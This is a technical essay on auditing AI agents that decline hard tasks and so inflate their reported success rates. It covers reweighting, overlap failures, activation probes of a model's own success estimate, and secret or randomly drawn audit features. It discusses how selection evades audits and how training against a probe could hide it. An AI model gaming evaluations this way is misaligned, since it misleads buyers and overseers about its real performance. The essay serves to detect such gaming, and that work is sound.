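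On other tickets, the best possible AUC may be higher. Al-Haque and Johnson's agent solved half of its tasks in every run and a third of them in none, so a perfect predictor would have scored far above their AUC of 0.86. If a predictor explains a share R² of the variation in the chance of success, and attempt rates are equal across bands of its score, the earlier ceiling on the selection gain falls only to √(1 − R²) of its former value. A predictor would therefore have to explain 75% of the variation to halve the ceiling. The standard deviation of the agent's success rates was about 46 points, which allows a gain of up to 37 points at an attempt rate of 60%. Al-Haque and Johnson's features explained 41% of the variation in success rates between tasks, which reduces the standard deviation to about 35 points and the ceiling to 29.

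### Averaging the predictions instead

The auditor could also average the predicted chances instead of relying on the attempted tickets. Suppose the predictor learned from tickets like the buyer's, all of which the agent had to attempt. With marks that are 80% correct, its calibrated predictions for the four groups are 89%, 71%, 73% and 37%. Their average is 67.5%, which is exactly right, even though the predictor is often wrong about individual tickets.

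The auditor must average the predictions over all 1,000 tickets. The declined tickets are harder than predicted and the attempted ones are easier, so the errors cancel in the full average. Combining the 495 observed fixes with predictions for only the 400 declined tickets gives 73.3%, which is too high because the errors on the declined tickets remain.

A buyer with such training data would already know the agent's full-set success rate and would not need a predictor. In practice, the training cases come from elsewhere, so the estimate is only as good as the predictor's calibration on the new tickets. Zhou and colleagues report encouraging results on new benchmarks, where the assessor based on rated demands had an average calibration error of about 4 points, compared with 11 for embeddings and 12 for the fine-tuned model. The average prediction can't differ from the true success rate by more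 than the calibration error on the same cases, so an error of 4 points would have been small enough to reject the first agent.

However, the 4-point figure summarizes many benchmarks, and the error on any one may be larger. The benchmarks also consisted mostly of questions rather than agents' work. For coding agents, public tasks may also be easier than private ones. Al-Haque and Johnson warn that their agent's model learned from public code and may therefore solve tasks from familiar repositories more often. A predictor trained on those results would then overrate the agent on code outside the model's training data.

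### Training only on attempted cases

An auditor without benchmark results might train the predictor on the 600 tickets that the agent attempted. The predictor would then estimate the chance of success among attempted tickets with given features. This equals the chance among all tickets with those features only if outcomes are missing at random, which is the assumption in doubt. Averaging the predictions over the full set is therefore the same as reweighting, and with length as the only feature it gives 82.5% again.

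Testing the predictor on attempted tickets it has not seen won't reveal the problem, because the same selection shaped both the training and test cases. For long tickets that the 80%-accurate process marks "no log", the predictor gives a 58% chance of success, and 58% of the attempted ones succeed, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If the agent had attempted all of these tickets, only 37% would have succeeded.

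The size of the error depends on what the features miss. If they identified without error whether a ticket has a log, training on the 600 tickets would work, because the agent took the tickets without logs in order of arrival and its results on them are representative. But if the agent had stopped after the 500 tickets with logs, every training case would have a log, and no fitting method could show from those cases that a missing log matters. The predictor would predict 95% success on short tickets and 85% on long ones, with or without a log, and would estimate the full-set rate at 90%.

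### Difficulty specific to one system

Other systems' results on the buyer's tickets are free of this selection if those systems attempted every ticket. But the results show how hard the tickets are for those systems, not necessarily for the new agent. Suppose several older agents never read logs, and fix tickets equally often whether or not the tickets include logs. A difficulty score built from their results could predict their successes very well but would not separate the tickets the new agent favours from those it avoids, so the audit would still report 82.5%.

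The formula that Ge and colleagues use assumes that no task is unusually easy for one particular agent. If one task has a lower β than another, every agent is more likely to succeed on it, whatever the agent's ability. This is a reasonable approximation for current agents. When Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to all the results, including those used for testing, it reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.95. These figures are an upper limit on how well the formula can do, and they partly reflect differences in ability between agents. Some tasks could still be unusually easy for one agent, and an agent that judges its own chances will also select tasks on that basis.

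*100 instances is all you need* compared predictors trained for a particular language model with generic ones, and the specific predictors were usually only slightly better. This suggests that most of what the predictors' features could predict was common to many models. It is weaker evidence that the same questions were difficult for each model, because the features may have missed what was peculiar to each one. Al-Haque and Johnson expect coding agents to differ in such ways. For example, wide directory structures were hard for their agent, but another agent might search for files differently.

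An assessor trained on the system's own results can learn some of what makes a task difficult for that system. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) describes earlier work on more than 100 tasks in which assessors predicted language models' success better than the models' own confidence did. An audit that uses such an assessor could still fail, because a system that predicts its own success less accurately overall may still use a cue that the assessor misses.

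The system's own ratings are another source. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 language models to rate their work on several scales from 1 to 10. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than stated confidence. An auditor could ask for such ratings before the system decides whether to attempt a case, but the system would then be supplying a covariate for its own audit. (Predictors built on a model's internal activations do not depend on what it reports.)

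### More complete controls leave fewer comparisons

Suppose the auditor solves these problems and keeps improving the controls until they capture almost everything in the full input. Let W stand for the controls, which may include the difficulty score, and let s and A be the chance of success and the attempt indicator, as before. Reweighting by W gives the right answer if two conditions hold for every value w found among the declined cases:

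missing at random: E[s | W = w, A = 1] = E[s | W = w, A = 0]

overlap: P(A = 1 | W = w) > 0.

If W is the whole of Z, missing at random holds by Choe and colleagues' proof. But if the system follows a fixed rule, Z determines whether it attempts the case. P(A = 1 | Z) is then 0 for every declined case, so overlap fails there. Choe and colleagues point out that such a system could perform arbitrarily badly on the cases it declines without affecting anything the evaluator observes.

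Coarser controls do not solve this problem. Suppose a system attempts a case exactly when s is at least c, and a group of cases with the same W includes a declined one. If the group also contains attempted cases, their average s is at least c, while the average for the declined cases is below c, so missing at random fails. If the group contains no attempted cases, overlap fails. Unless the system attempts every case, no choice of covariates can satisfy both conditions.

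A real system has only an imperfect estimate of s. Within a mixed group, the attempted cases are then those with higher estimates, and missing at random can hold only if the estimates don't help predict success once W is known. The auditor must have all the relevant information that the system has, and something unrelated to success must still make the system attempt some of the cases it would normally decline.

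In the ticket trial, the leftover budget did this, because the agent spent it on tickets without logs in order of arrival. If the agent had stopped after the 500 tickets with logs, better marks would not have helped:

| Marks that are correct | Attempt rate among tickets marked "no log" | Reweighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 95% | 5% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | none |

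The true rate is 67.5% throughout. Every attempted ticket has a log, including those the predictor marks wrongly, so the reweighted rate stays the same as the predictor improves. Once the marks are perfect, that rate can no longer be calculated, because half the tickets belong to groups that the agent never attempts. Worst-case bounds then put the full-set rate between 45% and 95%, which is a wide range but contains the true rate, while the reweighted rate was precise but wrong.

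D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, describe the same tension in observational studies, where adding covariates makes it easier to predict who gets the treatment. They focus on strict overlap, which requires every kind of case to have a chance of treatment between η and 1 − η, for some fixed η above zero. Many estimators need this because they divide by that chance. In the audit, an attempted case that the agent had a 1% chance of attempting would count as 100 cases.

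Strict overlap is very hard to satisfy when there are many features. Suppose a system attempts half its cases and η is 10%. By D'Amour and colleagues' bound, the attempted and declined cases can then differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations on the average feature if there are 100 independent features, and by 0.027 if there are 10,000. An auditor needs only the lower limit on the attempt rate, since a kind of case that the system always attempts has no missing outcomes. Dropping the upper limit loosens the bound only slightly. Correlated features, such as those in text embeddings, can loosen it much more, but the differences may well still exceed the bound if the system decides from the full input.

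An auditor can look for this problem by training a second model to predict which cases the system attempts. If the system attempted only 2% of a large group the model identifies, η cannot be above 2%. Dropping such cases may leave very few. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if a model correctly classifies cases as attempted or declined 98% of the time, at most 20% of all cases can have an attempt rate between 10% and 90%.

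Combining the features into one difficulty score makes the overlap requirement easier to meet. If the score captures all the information in the features that is relevant to success, the auditor needs overlap only between cases with similar scores, rather than between cases that match on thousands of features. For the same reason, the auditor should leave out features that predict attempts but not success, such as a ticket's arrival time. The score helps most when a system declines cases for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If a system declines the cases it expects to fail, a score that predicts success well will also predict which cases it declines, so there will be less overlap even between cases with similar scores.

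Choe and colleagues suggest that in safety-critical uses, a policy may have to require that the system have some chance of attempting every input. They also cite research in which deliberately random abstention improved performance on unfamiliar data, so this requirement need not always burden the system's owner. Without the requirement, the auditor can restore overlap by making the system attempt a random sample of the cases it declined.

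## Reading the model's own estimate of its chances

A difficulty predictor learns from the text of the cases, not from the system, so it can miss the cue the system uses. If the system declines cases when it predicts that it will fail, the audit is missing that prediction. Language models often contain an internal success estimate, meaning information present before the model answers that predicts whether its answer will be correct. An auditor who could read this estimate could add it to the recorded covariates.

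Suppose the agent in the ticket trial chooses which tickets to attempt based on its estimate, the ticket's length and nothing else related to success. An auditor who recorded both the estimate and the length could then treat outcomes as missing at random, even without having thought of logs. But the agent would attempt few tickets with low estimates, so overlap would be poor. The estimate is therefore more useful for detecting hidden selection than for correcting it.

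### How a probe finds the estimate

No part of a model carries the label "estimate", so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. These are the numbers that each layer computes for each token (a word or part of a word). Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest possible probes:

1. Give the model questions with known answers, and record one layer's activations at the last token of each question, before the model produces any of its answer.
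2. Let the model answer, and mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Average the activations over the questions it got right, and separately over those it got wrong.
4. Subtract the second average from the first to get a direction, w.
5. Score each new question by how far its activations, h, lie along that direction from m, the midpoint between the two averages:

score = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for right answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question at (5, 2) scores (2.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2.3, which is positive and so puts it on the side of the right answers. The score ranks questions but is not a probability.

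The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe on general trivia and compared it with a predictor that used text embeddings of the same questions, and with the confidence the model stated when asked. Averaged over the six models, the AUCs were:

| Test questions | Text embeddings | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
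| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Embeddings did slightly better on the kind of question used for training, but the probe usually did better on other factual questions and on sums. But for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the model's stated confidence predicted its success on sums better (0.91) than the probe did (0.84).

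Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal about the model's own competence that the question's text does not. Their comparison with text embeddings is not quite strong enough to show this. Embeddings were also the worst predictor on new benchmarks in tests by Zhou and colleagues, where ratings of each question's demands did much better, so a better text-based predictor might narrow the gap.

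The probe needs little training data. About 160 trivia questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540. Its failure on GSM8K seems to come from poor transfer between datasets. Probes generally predicted fairly well on the dataset they were trained on, so activations may also contain information about success in mathematics, but along a different direction.

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions even though the prompt asked for an answer. The probe gave these questions lower scores than questions the models answered wrongly, as one would expect if a model declines when its estimate of its chances is low. However, the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they trained the probe, so the probe's direction may partly reflect whatever makes a model decline.

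A model may decline a question for reasons other than expecting to fail. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the obscure questions about earlier events, though it failed about two-thirds of them. The refusals seem to have been triggered by dates in the questions rather than by low expected success, and an auditor who had recorded the dates could have seen this.

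### Whether the probe reads the model or the question

A probe may do well just by recognising hard questions, in which case it adds little to a text-based predictor. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by predicting one model's success from another model's activations. They used three models of similar size, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, the other model's activations predicted success about as well as the model's own for all three models in mathematics, and for two of the three models on factual questions.

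One reason is that the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Where they differed, a model's own activations predicted its success better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but still gave no advantage in mathematics. These disagreements matter most in an audit that already controls for general difficulty, because they include the cases that are unusually easy for the system under audit.

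The answer also depends on the model. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four predictors that used only features of the question. For Qwen3-1.7B, the activations improved accuracy in predicting right answers by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, on samples from two other question sets, the improvement was 21 to 25 points. An auditor should therefore report the accuracy of a text-based predictor alongside every probe result.

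The result closest to the ticket trial comes from programming. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a model with 4 billion parameters 444 programming problems and trained a probe to predict from its activations, recorded before it wrote any code, whether the code would be correct. The probe's AUC was 0.881 on problems it had not seen. Problem length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, so Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that could be linearly predicted from length, and the probe's AUC fell only to 0.842.

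An auditor who had recorded only length would miss most of this signal. But the study did not control for the benchmark's grades of easy, medium and hard, which an auditor could also record. Short programming problems also differ from repairs to a large repository, where much of the relevant information lies outside the ticket.

### Estimates that form during reasoning

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems. On mathematics, their linear probe reached an AUC of 0.84 for one small model, compared with 0.64 for a predictor based on the words in the problem. This supports the view that the trivia probe failed on GSM8K because it was trained on trivia, though a model that reasons at length may also have little information about its chances when it has only read the question.

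They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three settings for how much it reasons. Each answer was the most common of five attempts:

| Reasoning | Success rate | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Words in the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got worse as the model reasoned longer and succeeded more often. A small neural network recovered most of the lost performance at the highest reasoning setting, but it did not help in a second test, which ranked competition problems by how often the model solved them. In that test, the linear probe's rank correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 between the low and high reasoning settings, and the network's fell from 0.44 to 0.11.

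The same competition problems' difficulty for students remained easy to read at every setting, with a correlation of at least 0.83, but it increasingly diverged from the model's own chances of success as the model reasoned more. An auditor who trained a probe on difficulty labels from people could therefore predict those labels very accurately but learn little about which cases this system will fail by its own estimate.

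An alternative is to read the activations later. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted success on logic puzzles with an AUC of 0.758. On a second set of puzzles, simple facts about the question combined with the probabilities of the model's words predicted success about as well as the probe. The probe did detect more than puzzle difficulty, because when given a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, it scored the right one higher 74% of the time, though this result rests on only 73 pairs.

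A language model that read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well as the probe. If an agent's reasoning is visible, the auditor may therefore get much of the same information by reading it.

A probe applied late in a response may detect whether an answer already given is correct rather than predict success. In an earlier test, Kirin read everything before the line that gave the final answer, and later found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. For the same reason, an auditor should read the activations at the same stage for attempted and declined tickets, before the agent has begun a repair or announced that it will decline.

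### What a model represents, reports and uses

Asking the model for its estimate would be easier than training a probe, but models do not always report information that their activations contain. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) changed a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. In the released version, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. When the researchers made the change six layers later, the released model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

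These were artificial disturbances rather than estimates of success, so the numbers may not carry over to audits. The results do show that an auditor cannot infer from a poor report that the information is missing. They also show that readable information need not affect behaviour, because a probe beat guessing even on an untrained network with random weights.

Kumaran and colleagues studied the estimate that a model acts on. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predicted both the confidence implied by the answer probabilities and the confidence the model stated, but neither measure captured everything in the activations. The same activations separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly, with an AUC of 0.59. Once the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence, any further information about correctness in the activations did not help predict which questions Gemma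 declined.

A correctness probe looks for whatever predicts success, which may not be what the system acts on. The distinction matters less for finding an inflated success rate than for explaining the system's choices, because selecting on a poor estimate raises the rate very little. (The steering experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is better evidence about what causes a model to decline.)

### Comparing the estimate within strata

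To test for hidden selection, the auditor has the model read every ticket, attempted or declined, under a prompt that does not offer the option of declining. This keeps the decision to decline from influencing the estimate. The auditor then compares the probe's scores for attempted and declined tickets within each stratum. To check whether chance could explain a gap, the auditor can shuffle the "attempted" and "declined" labels within strata many times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

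Suppose the probe marks each ticket in the trial as promising or unpromising, and its marks match the presence of a log 80% of the time, as the earlier difficulty predictor's did. It then marks 210 of the 300 attempted short tickets (70%) and 40 of the 200 declined ones (20%) as promising. The figures for long tickets are the same.

Each gap of 50 percentage points is about 13 times its standard error. The auditor removed less than a quarter of the error by reweighting with marks of this quality, but such marks are easily good enough to detect the selection. Even marks that were right only 55% of the time would give an expected gap of about 8 points, or 2.6 standard errors across the two strata.

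If the probe predicts success within strata, a gap shows selection on expected success, so the reweighted rate is probably too high. An agent that was only following advice to reproduce each bug first would produce the same gap, so the gap doesn't show intent.

The gap between attempted and declined tickets also does not show how large the selection gain is. If a log raised the chance of success by only 5 points, instead of 30 on short tickets and 60 on long ones, 70% of attempted tickets and 20% of declined ones would still look promising, but the gain would be 1.7 points rather than 15. To estimate the gain, the auditor would have to convert the scores into calibrated probabilities. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical statements, found that raw probe outputs were severely miscalibrated.

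Finding no gap is weak evidence against selection, because the probe may predict success poorly on these cases, or the agent may form its estimate after the auditor takes the reading.

The training data can also create a false gap. If the system could decline the training cases and the auditor counted declined cases as failures, the probe may learn to predict declining rather than failure. It would then give low scores to declined tickets whether or not they were harder. The auditor can avoid this by training the probe only on cases the system had to attempt.

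### Changing the scoring rule

The within-stratum test finds a correlation under one set of instructions. The auditor can learn more about how the system chooses by changing the system's rewards and penalties and observing which cases it drops. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses a version of the abstention rewards with a threshold τ. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, an error scores −τ, and declining scores 0, so an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above τ.

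Suppose one agent compares its chances with the threshold and another attempts every ticket that has a log. Both have budgets large enough for any number of tickets.

| Threshold | Attempted by the agent that compares its chances | Attempted by the agent that looks for logs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | 500 |
| 75% | 500 | 500 |
| 90% | 250 | 500 |

At a threshold of 75%, both agents attempt the same tickets, so the within-stratum test cannot distinguish them. Changing the threshold can, because the agent that compares its chances with the threshold stops attempting the short tickets without logs as the threshold rises from 50% to 75%, and the long tickets with logs as it rises to 90%.

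The auditor should check which cases drop out as well as how many. An agent that follows the rule will drop the tickets with the lowest estimates first, and will not attempt a ticket at a high threshold if it declined that ticket at a lower one. In Moon, for example, a model trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test specified in advance, mainly because its individual choices often disagreed with the rule it had been trained to follow.

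The auditor should collect the model's estimates before mentioning any threshold, because Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence already reflected the instruction when the threshold was in the prompt. The weight of confidence relative to the threshold also varied between models. One point of confidence offset 1.8 points of threshold for GPT-4o, but 0.66 for Gemma. A system can therefore be using its estimate even if its choices don't change exactly as the rule requires.

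A system that ignores the rule may still be selecting by its estimate, using its own fixed threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that language models kept answering almost every question even when penalties for errors were so high that they should have declined most of them. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini responded much more to the reward for declining than to the penalty for errors, so an auditor should vary both. The auditor must keep the rest of the prompt the same, because in Moon's experiments adding one line about how to decline had a far larger effect than changing the threshold.

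If the system's choices change when the rule changes, the auditor has good evidence that the system weighs its chances against the payoffs. This is not evidence that the system intends to mislead anyone, because the auditor told it to weigh them.

### Access, training cases and transfer

To use a probe, an auditor needs the model's activations, so the developer of a closed system would have to give access to the weights or run the probe itself. If the developer supplies only the scores, the auditor has to trust them. An auditor could train a probe on an open model instead, but the results of Ashuach and colleagues suggest that this works worst where the two models succeed on different questions. Access is easier with a system like Google's repair filter, which already produces an explicit estimate for each bug, because the auditor can ask for the records. To change the scoring rule, the auditor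 needs only permission to run the system with a different prompt.

The probe also needs training cases with known outcomes, and, as with a difficulty predictor, these should not be limited to cases the system chose to attempt. Making the agent attempt 160 random tickets from the buyer's workload would probably provide enough cases to train a probe, but the success rate on those tickets would already estimate the full-set rate with a standard error of about 3.7 points. A probe is therefore most useful when its training cases come from elsewhere, and the auditor must then rely on it to transfer to the buyer's tickets.

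Evidence is mixed on whether these probes transfer to new datasets. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe applied during a model's reasoning transferred well between GSM8K and a set of olympiad problems. Kazei found that the probe for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of its advantage on new question sets, while the probes for the other two models lost nearly all of theirs. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set of questions about common misconceptions had AUCs of only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets at once raised the scores substantially.

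A probe with an AUC below 0.5 is worse than an uninformative one because it tends to rank harder cases as easier. An auditor using it could find the gap in the wrong direction and conclude that the agent had favoured hard tickets. The auditor can partly check for this by testing whether the probe predicts success among attempted tickets within each stratum, though selection leaves less variation to predict.

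Training can also change the signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared base models with the chat models made from them, using probes for several kinds of false statement. Probes transferred less well between ordinary falsehoods and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the chat models than in the base models. The later training had apparently made the two signals less similar, although nobody had trained the models to avoid a probe.

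An auditor should therefore retrain the probe for each new version of a system. The probe is more likely to stop reading the estimate correctly if the developer rewards a model for passing the within-stratum test, or keeps whichever version shows the smallest gap. The gap may then shrink even though the system goes on choosing the same cases. To keep the test informative, the developer must not use its results to train the system or to choose between versions.

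## Keeping some audit features secret or drawing them at random

A developer that knows which features the auditor checks can balance those and select on others, much as private Medicare plans adapted to the new payment formula. An auditor can try to prevent this with a secret list of features that it reuses in every audit and never shows to the system or its developer. Alternatively, the auditor can build a large pool of candidate features, wait until the system has made its attempts, and then draw a few at random and code only those. The developer may know the whole pool, because it cannot predict which features will be drawn.

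### How often a random draw finds the selection

Suppose the pool contains 40 features and the agent's attempts are unbalanced on three of them, meaning that those features are more common, or less common, among attempted tickets than among declined ones. The auditor draws ten features. The draw misses all three unbalanced features only if each of them is among the 30 left in the pool, and the chance of that is

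(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) = 41%.

The auditor therefore draws at least one unbalanced feature about 59% of the time. Over three audits with independent draws, if the agent does not change, the chance is 1 − 0.41³, or about 93%. It depends heavily on how many features are unbalanced:

| Unbalanced features among the 40 | One audit | Three audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 58% |
| 3 | 59% | 93% |
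| 10 | 96% | over 99% |

The agent in the ticket trial selects on a single cue, the log, so one audit would probably miss it even if the pool included logs. A secret list of ten features, chosen at random once, is just as likely to miss it in the first audit. Repeating the audit with that list adds almost nothing, because each audit checks the same ten features.

These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every unbalanced feature they draw. If half of all tickets have a feature, the gap between how common it is among 600 attempted tickets and among 400 declined ones has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. An auditor who flags every gap significant at the 5% level has an 80% chance of flagging a true gap of 9 points. If all three unbalanced features had gaps of that size, the auditor would have about a 50% chance of flagging at least one in a single audit and an 87% chance over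 three.

The auditor will also flag some agents that have done nothing unusual. If ten features are all balanced apart from chance, and the tests are independent, testing each at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Over three audits, that chance rises to 79%. To keep it at about 5% over all three, the auditor can test each feature at the 0.17% level, but then a true gap must be about 13 points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of flagging it.

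That is a tolerable loss for a single feature. Logs raise the agent's chance of success by 45 points on average, and a gap of 13 points in how common they are would inflate the success rate by only 2.3 points. (The real gap in the trial is 83 points.) The greater danger is an agent that selects a little on each of many features, because its total gain could be large without any one gap being big enough to flag.

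### A test with covariates held back

A study of American teachers avoided that problem by combining the held-back covariates into one prediction. Some school districts rate teachers by value-added, an estimate of how much a teacher raises pupils' test scores after adjusting for the pupils' earlier scores and background. If a teacher's pupils have advantages that the adjustment leaves out, the rating will be too high. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, built such ratings from the records of a large school district and matched 90% of the observations to federal tax data. The tax data gave family income, retirement savings and the mother's age at the child's birth, none of which the ratings had used.

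The researchers predicted each pupil's test score from these parental characteristics, then measured how far the predicted scores rose with the teacher's rating. They expressed the result as forecast bias. If pupils assigned at random to a teacher rated one point higher gained only 0.9 points, the forecast bias would be 10%. Leaving out the parental data caused a bias of at most 0.3%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Pupils with richer parents had slightly better-rated teachers, but the link disappeared once the ratings took account of pupils' scores the year before.

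An auditor could use ten held-back features to predict each ticket's chance of success, then compare the average prediction for attempted and declined tickets of the same length. This replaces ten tests with one, in which small imbalances that all favour easy tickets add up. If the features included logs, the comparison would show the full average gap of 37.5 points, and therefore the whole selection gain of 15 points. The auditor could use the attempted tickets to estimate how much a log raises the chance of success, because 100 of them had no log.

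Chetty and colleagues could use the tax data to detect only the advantages those data reflected, and they wrote that bias from other characteristics "could still be substantial". They therefore ran another test based on staff changes. If a highly rated teacher leaves a school, the next year's pupils in that grade should score lower by the amount the ratings predict. The estimated bias was 2.6%, with an upper limit of 9.1%.

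Rothstein's *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2017) reproduced the staffing result in North Carolina but argued that the test was invalid. In grades where the teachers' average rating rose, the incoming pupils had also tended to score higher the year before, when those teachers had not yet taught them. After adjusting for this, Rothstein put the forecast bias at about 15%. Chetty and colleagues suggested that the pattern arises mechanically because the ratings are built from test scores. Rothstein replied that it also appears when he predicts pupils' scores from demographic traits alone, and the two sides have not agreed.

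Rothstein's objection is to the staffing test, and the 0.3% figure may well be correct for what it measures. But if the total bias is anywhere near 15%, the tax data missed nearly all of it, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different places. Rothstein notes that schools also assign pupils by personality, parents' requests and teachers' specialisms, which tax records may not reflect. Similarly, an auditor who finds ten secret features balanced has good evidence about those features and anything closely related to them, but much weaker evidence about other cues.

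### Whether uncertainty deters gaming

An audit that often misses selection may still discourage developers from attempting it. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they did not know which ones the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this reasoning holds. They cite American hospital report cards as an example of gaming, since hospitals knew more about their patients than the analysts did and could avoid the sick ones.

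In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier for him. If he puts effort e into the easier task and e′ into the harder one, the cost to him is ½(e + λe′)², where λ is greater than 1. To persuade him to do both, the employer would have to pay λ times as much for the harder task. But a worker who found the better-paid task easier would choose the same contract and do only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that if pay rises in proportion to measured performance, no menu of published pay rates can get both kinds of worker to do both tasks.

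The employer can instead toss a coin, after the work is done, to decide which task to pay for. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both. As long as he does, the gap between his efforts is

e − e′ = ln(λ)/(rβ),

where r measures his aversion to risk and β is the rate of pay. The gap narrows if he is more averse to risk, if the pay rate is higher or if he finds the tasks more nearly equal. A worker who does not mind risk will do only the easier task, as he would under published rates.

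Opacity is costly, because the employer must compensate the worker for the added risk. Published rates are better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if he is not risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the employer's need for balance is weaker than his preference for one task. If the employer needs balance strongly enough, opacity is better in three situations:

- The worker's preference between the tasks is slight.
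- The worker is very averse to risk, and the employer can measure performance accurately.
- Errors in measuring the two tasks are very small or almost perfectly correlated.

In these limiting cases, the employer does almost as well as if she knew the worker's preference.

A developer resembles the worker in that it knows more than the auditor about which features its system can exploit, and the auditor wants all of them balanced. The comparison is weaker on risk, since a large company with many contracts may care little about the uncertainty in one audit. But most audits end in a pass or a fail, so the chance of failing matters even to a developer that is not risk-averse. Suppose failure costs the developer L and the auditor always detects an unbalanced feature after drawing it. Selecting on three features is then worthwhile only if it brings in more than 0.59L, compared with 0.25L for selecting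 on one. The developer therefore has a reason to rely on one strong cue, such as the log. To deter that, L would have to exceed four times what the developer gains.

Ederer and colleagues also consider jobs with many tasks, where the employer pays for only a few, chosen at random. Paying for fewer tasks, with more at stake on each, makes the worker spread his effort more evenly but exposes him to more risk. An auditor who draws fewer features must likewise raise the penalty, because the audit is less likely to include an unbalanced one. If three of 40 features are unbalanced, drawing five instead of ten lowers the chance of including at least one of them from 59% to 34%.

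### Random rules, secret rules and accuracy

Computer scientists study a related problem, strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. Most of this research assumes that people know the decision rule. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Podimata (2025) finds that no one model has become standard for cases where people know only part of the rule.

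Randomness can remove the reason to game a rule even when everyone knows the probabilities. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which applicants have scores from 1 to 100 and those with 50 or more are qualified. Raising a score by one point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. If the cut-off is 50, unqualified applicants with 48 or 49 will raise their scores to reach it. A cut-off of 52 keeps them out, but qualified applicants with 50 or 51 must then raise their scores to get in. If the chance of acceptance instead rises by a third with each point, nobody gains by changing their score, though the rule makes some mistakes near the boundary. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of costs, everyone reports their true features under the most efficient random rule. Their results cover only one feature.

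Such a rule is unstable unless the decision-maker is bound to it. Once nobody is gaming, a sharp cut-off at 50 would be more accurate, so the decision-maker is tempted to switch. An auditor who has drawn features by lottery is similarly tempted to replace a dull one with one that looks more likely to reveal selection. If developers expect this, they will balance the obvious features and ignore the rest. Holding the lottery in public would prevent such substitutions.

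Braverman and Garg also point out that the law may require identical applicants to receive identical decisions. If two identical systems were unbalanced on the same three features and the auditor made a separate draw for each, they would get different results 48% of the time. Using the same draw for every system in a round of audits removes that inconsistency.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the theory to any number of features. The best random rule is never less accurate than the best fixed rule, because a random rule can put all its probability on one choice. They prove that the best random rule is strictly more accurate if the best fixed rules still make errors and two of them differ so much that no single response is the best way to game both. For audits, this suggests that a lottery between two feature lists helps when no single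 way of choosing tickets beats both. The lottery does not help against an agent that selects on a cue related to neither list, because that agent beats both.

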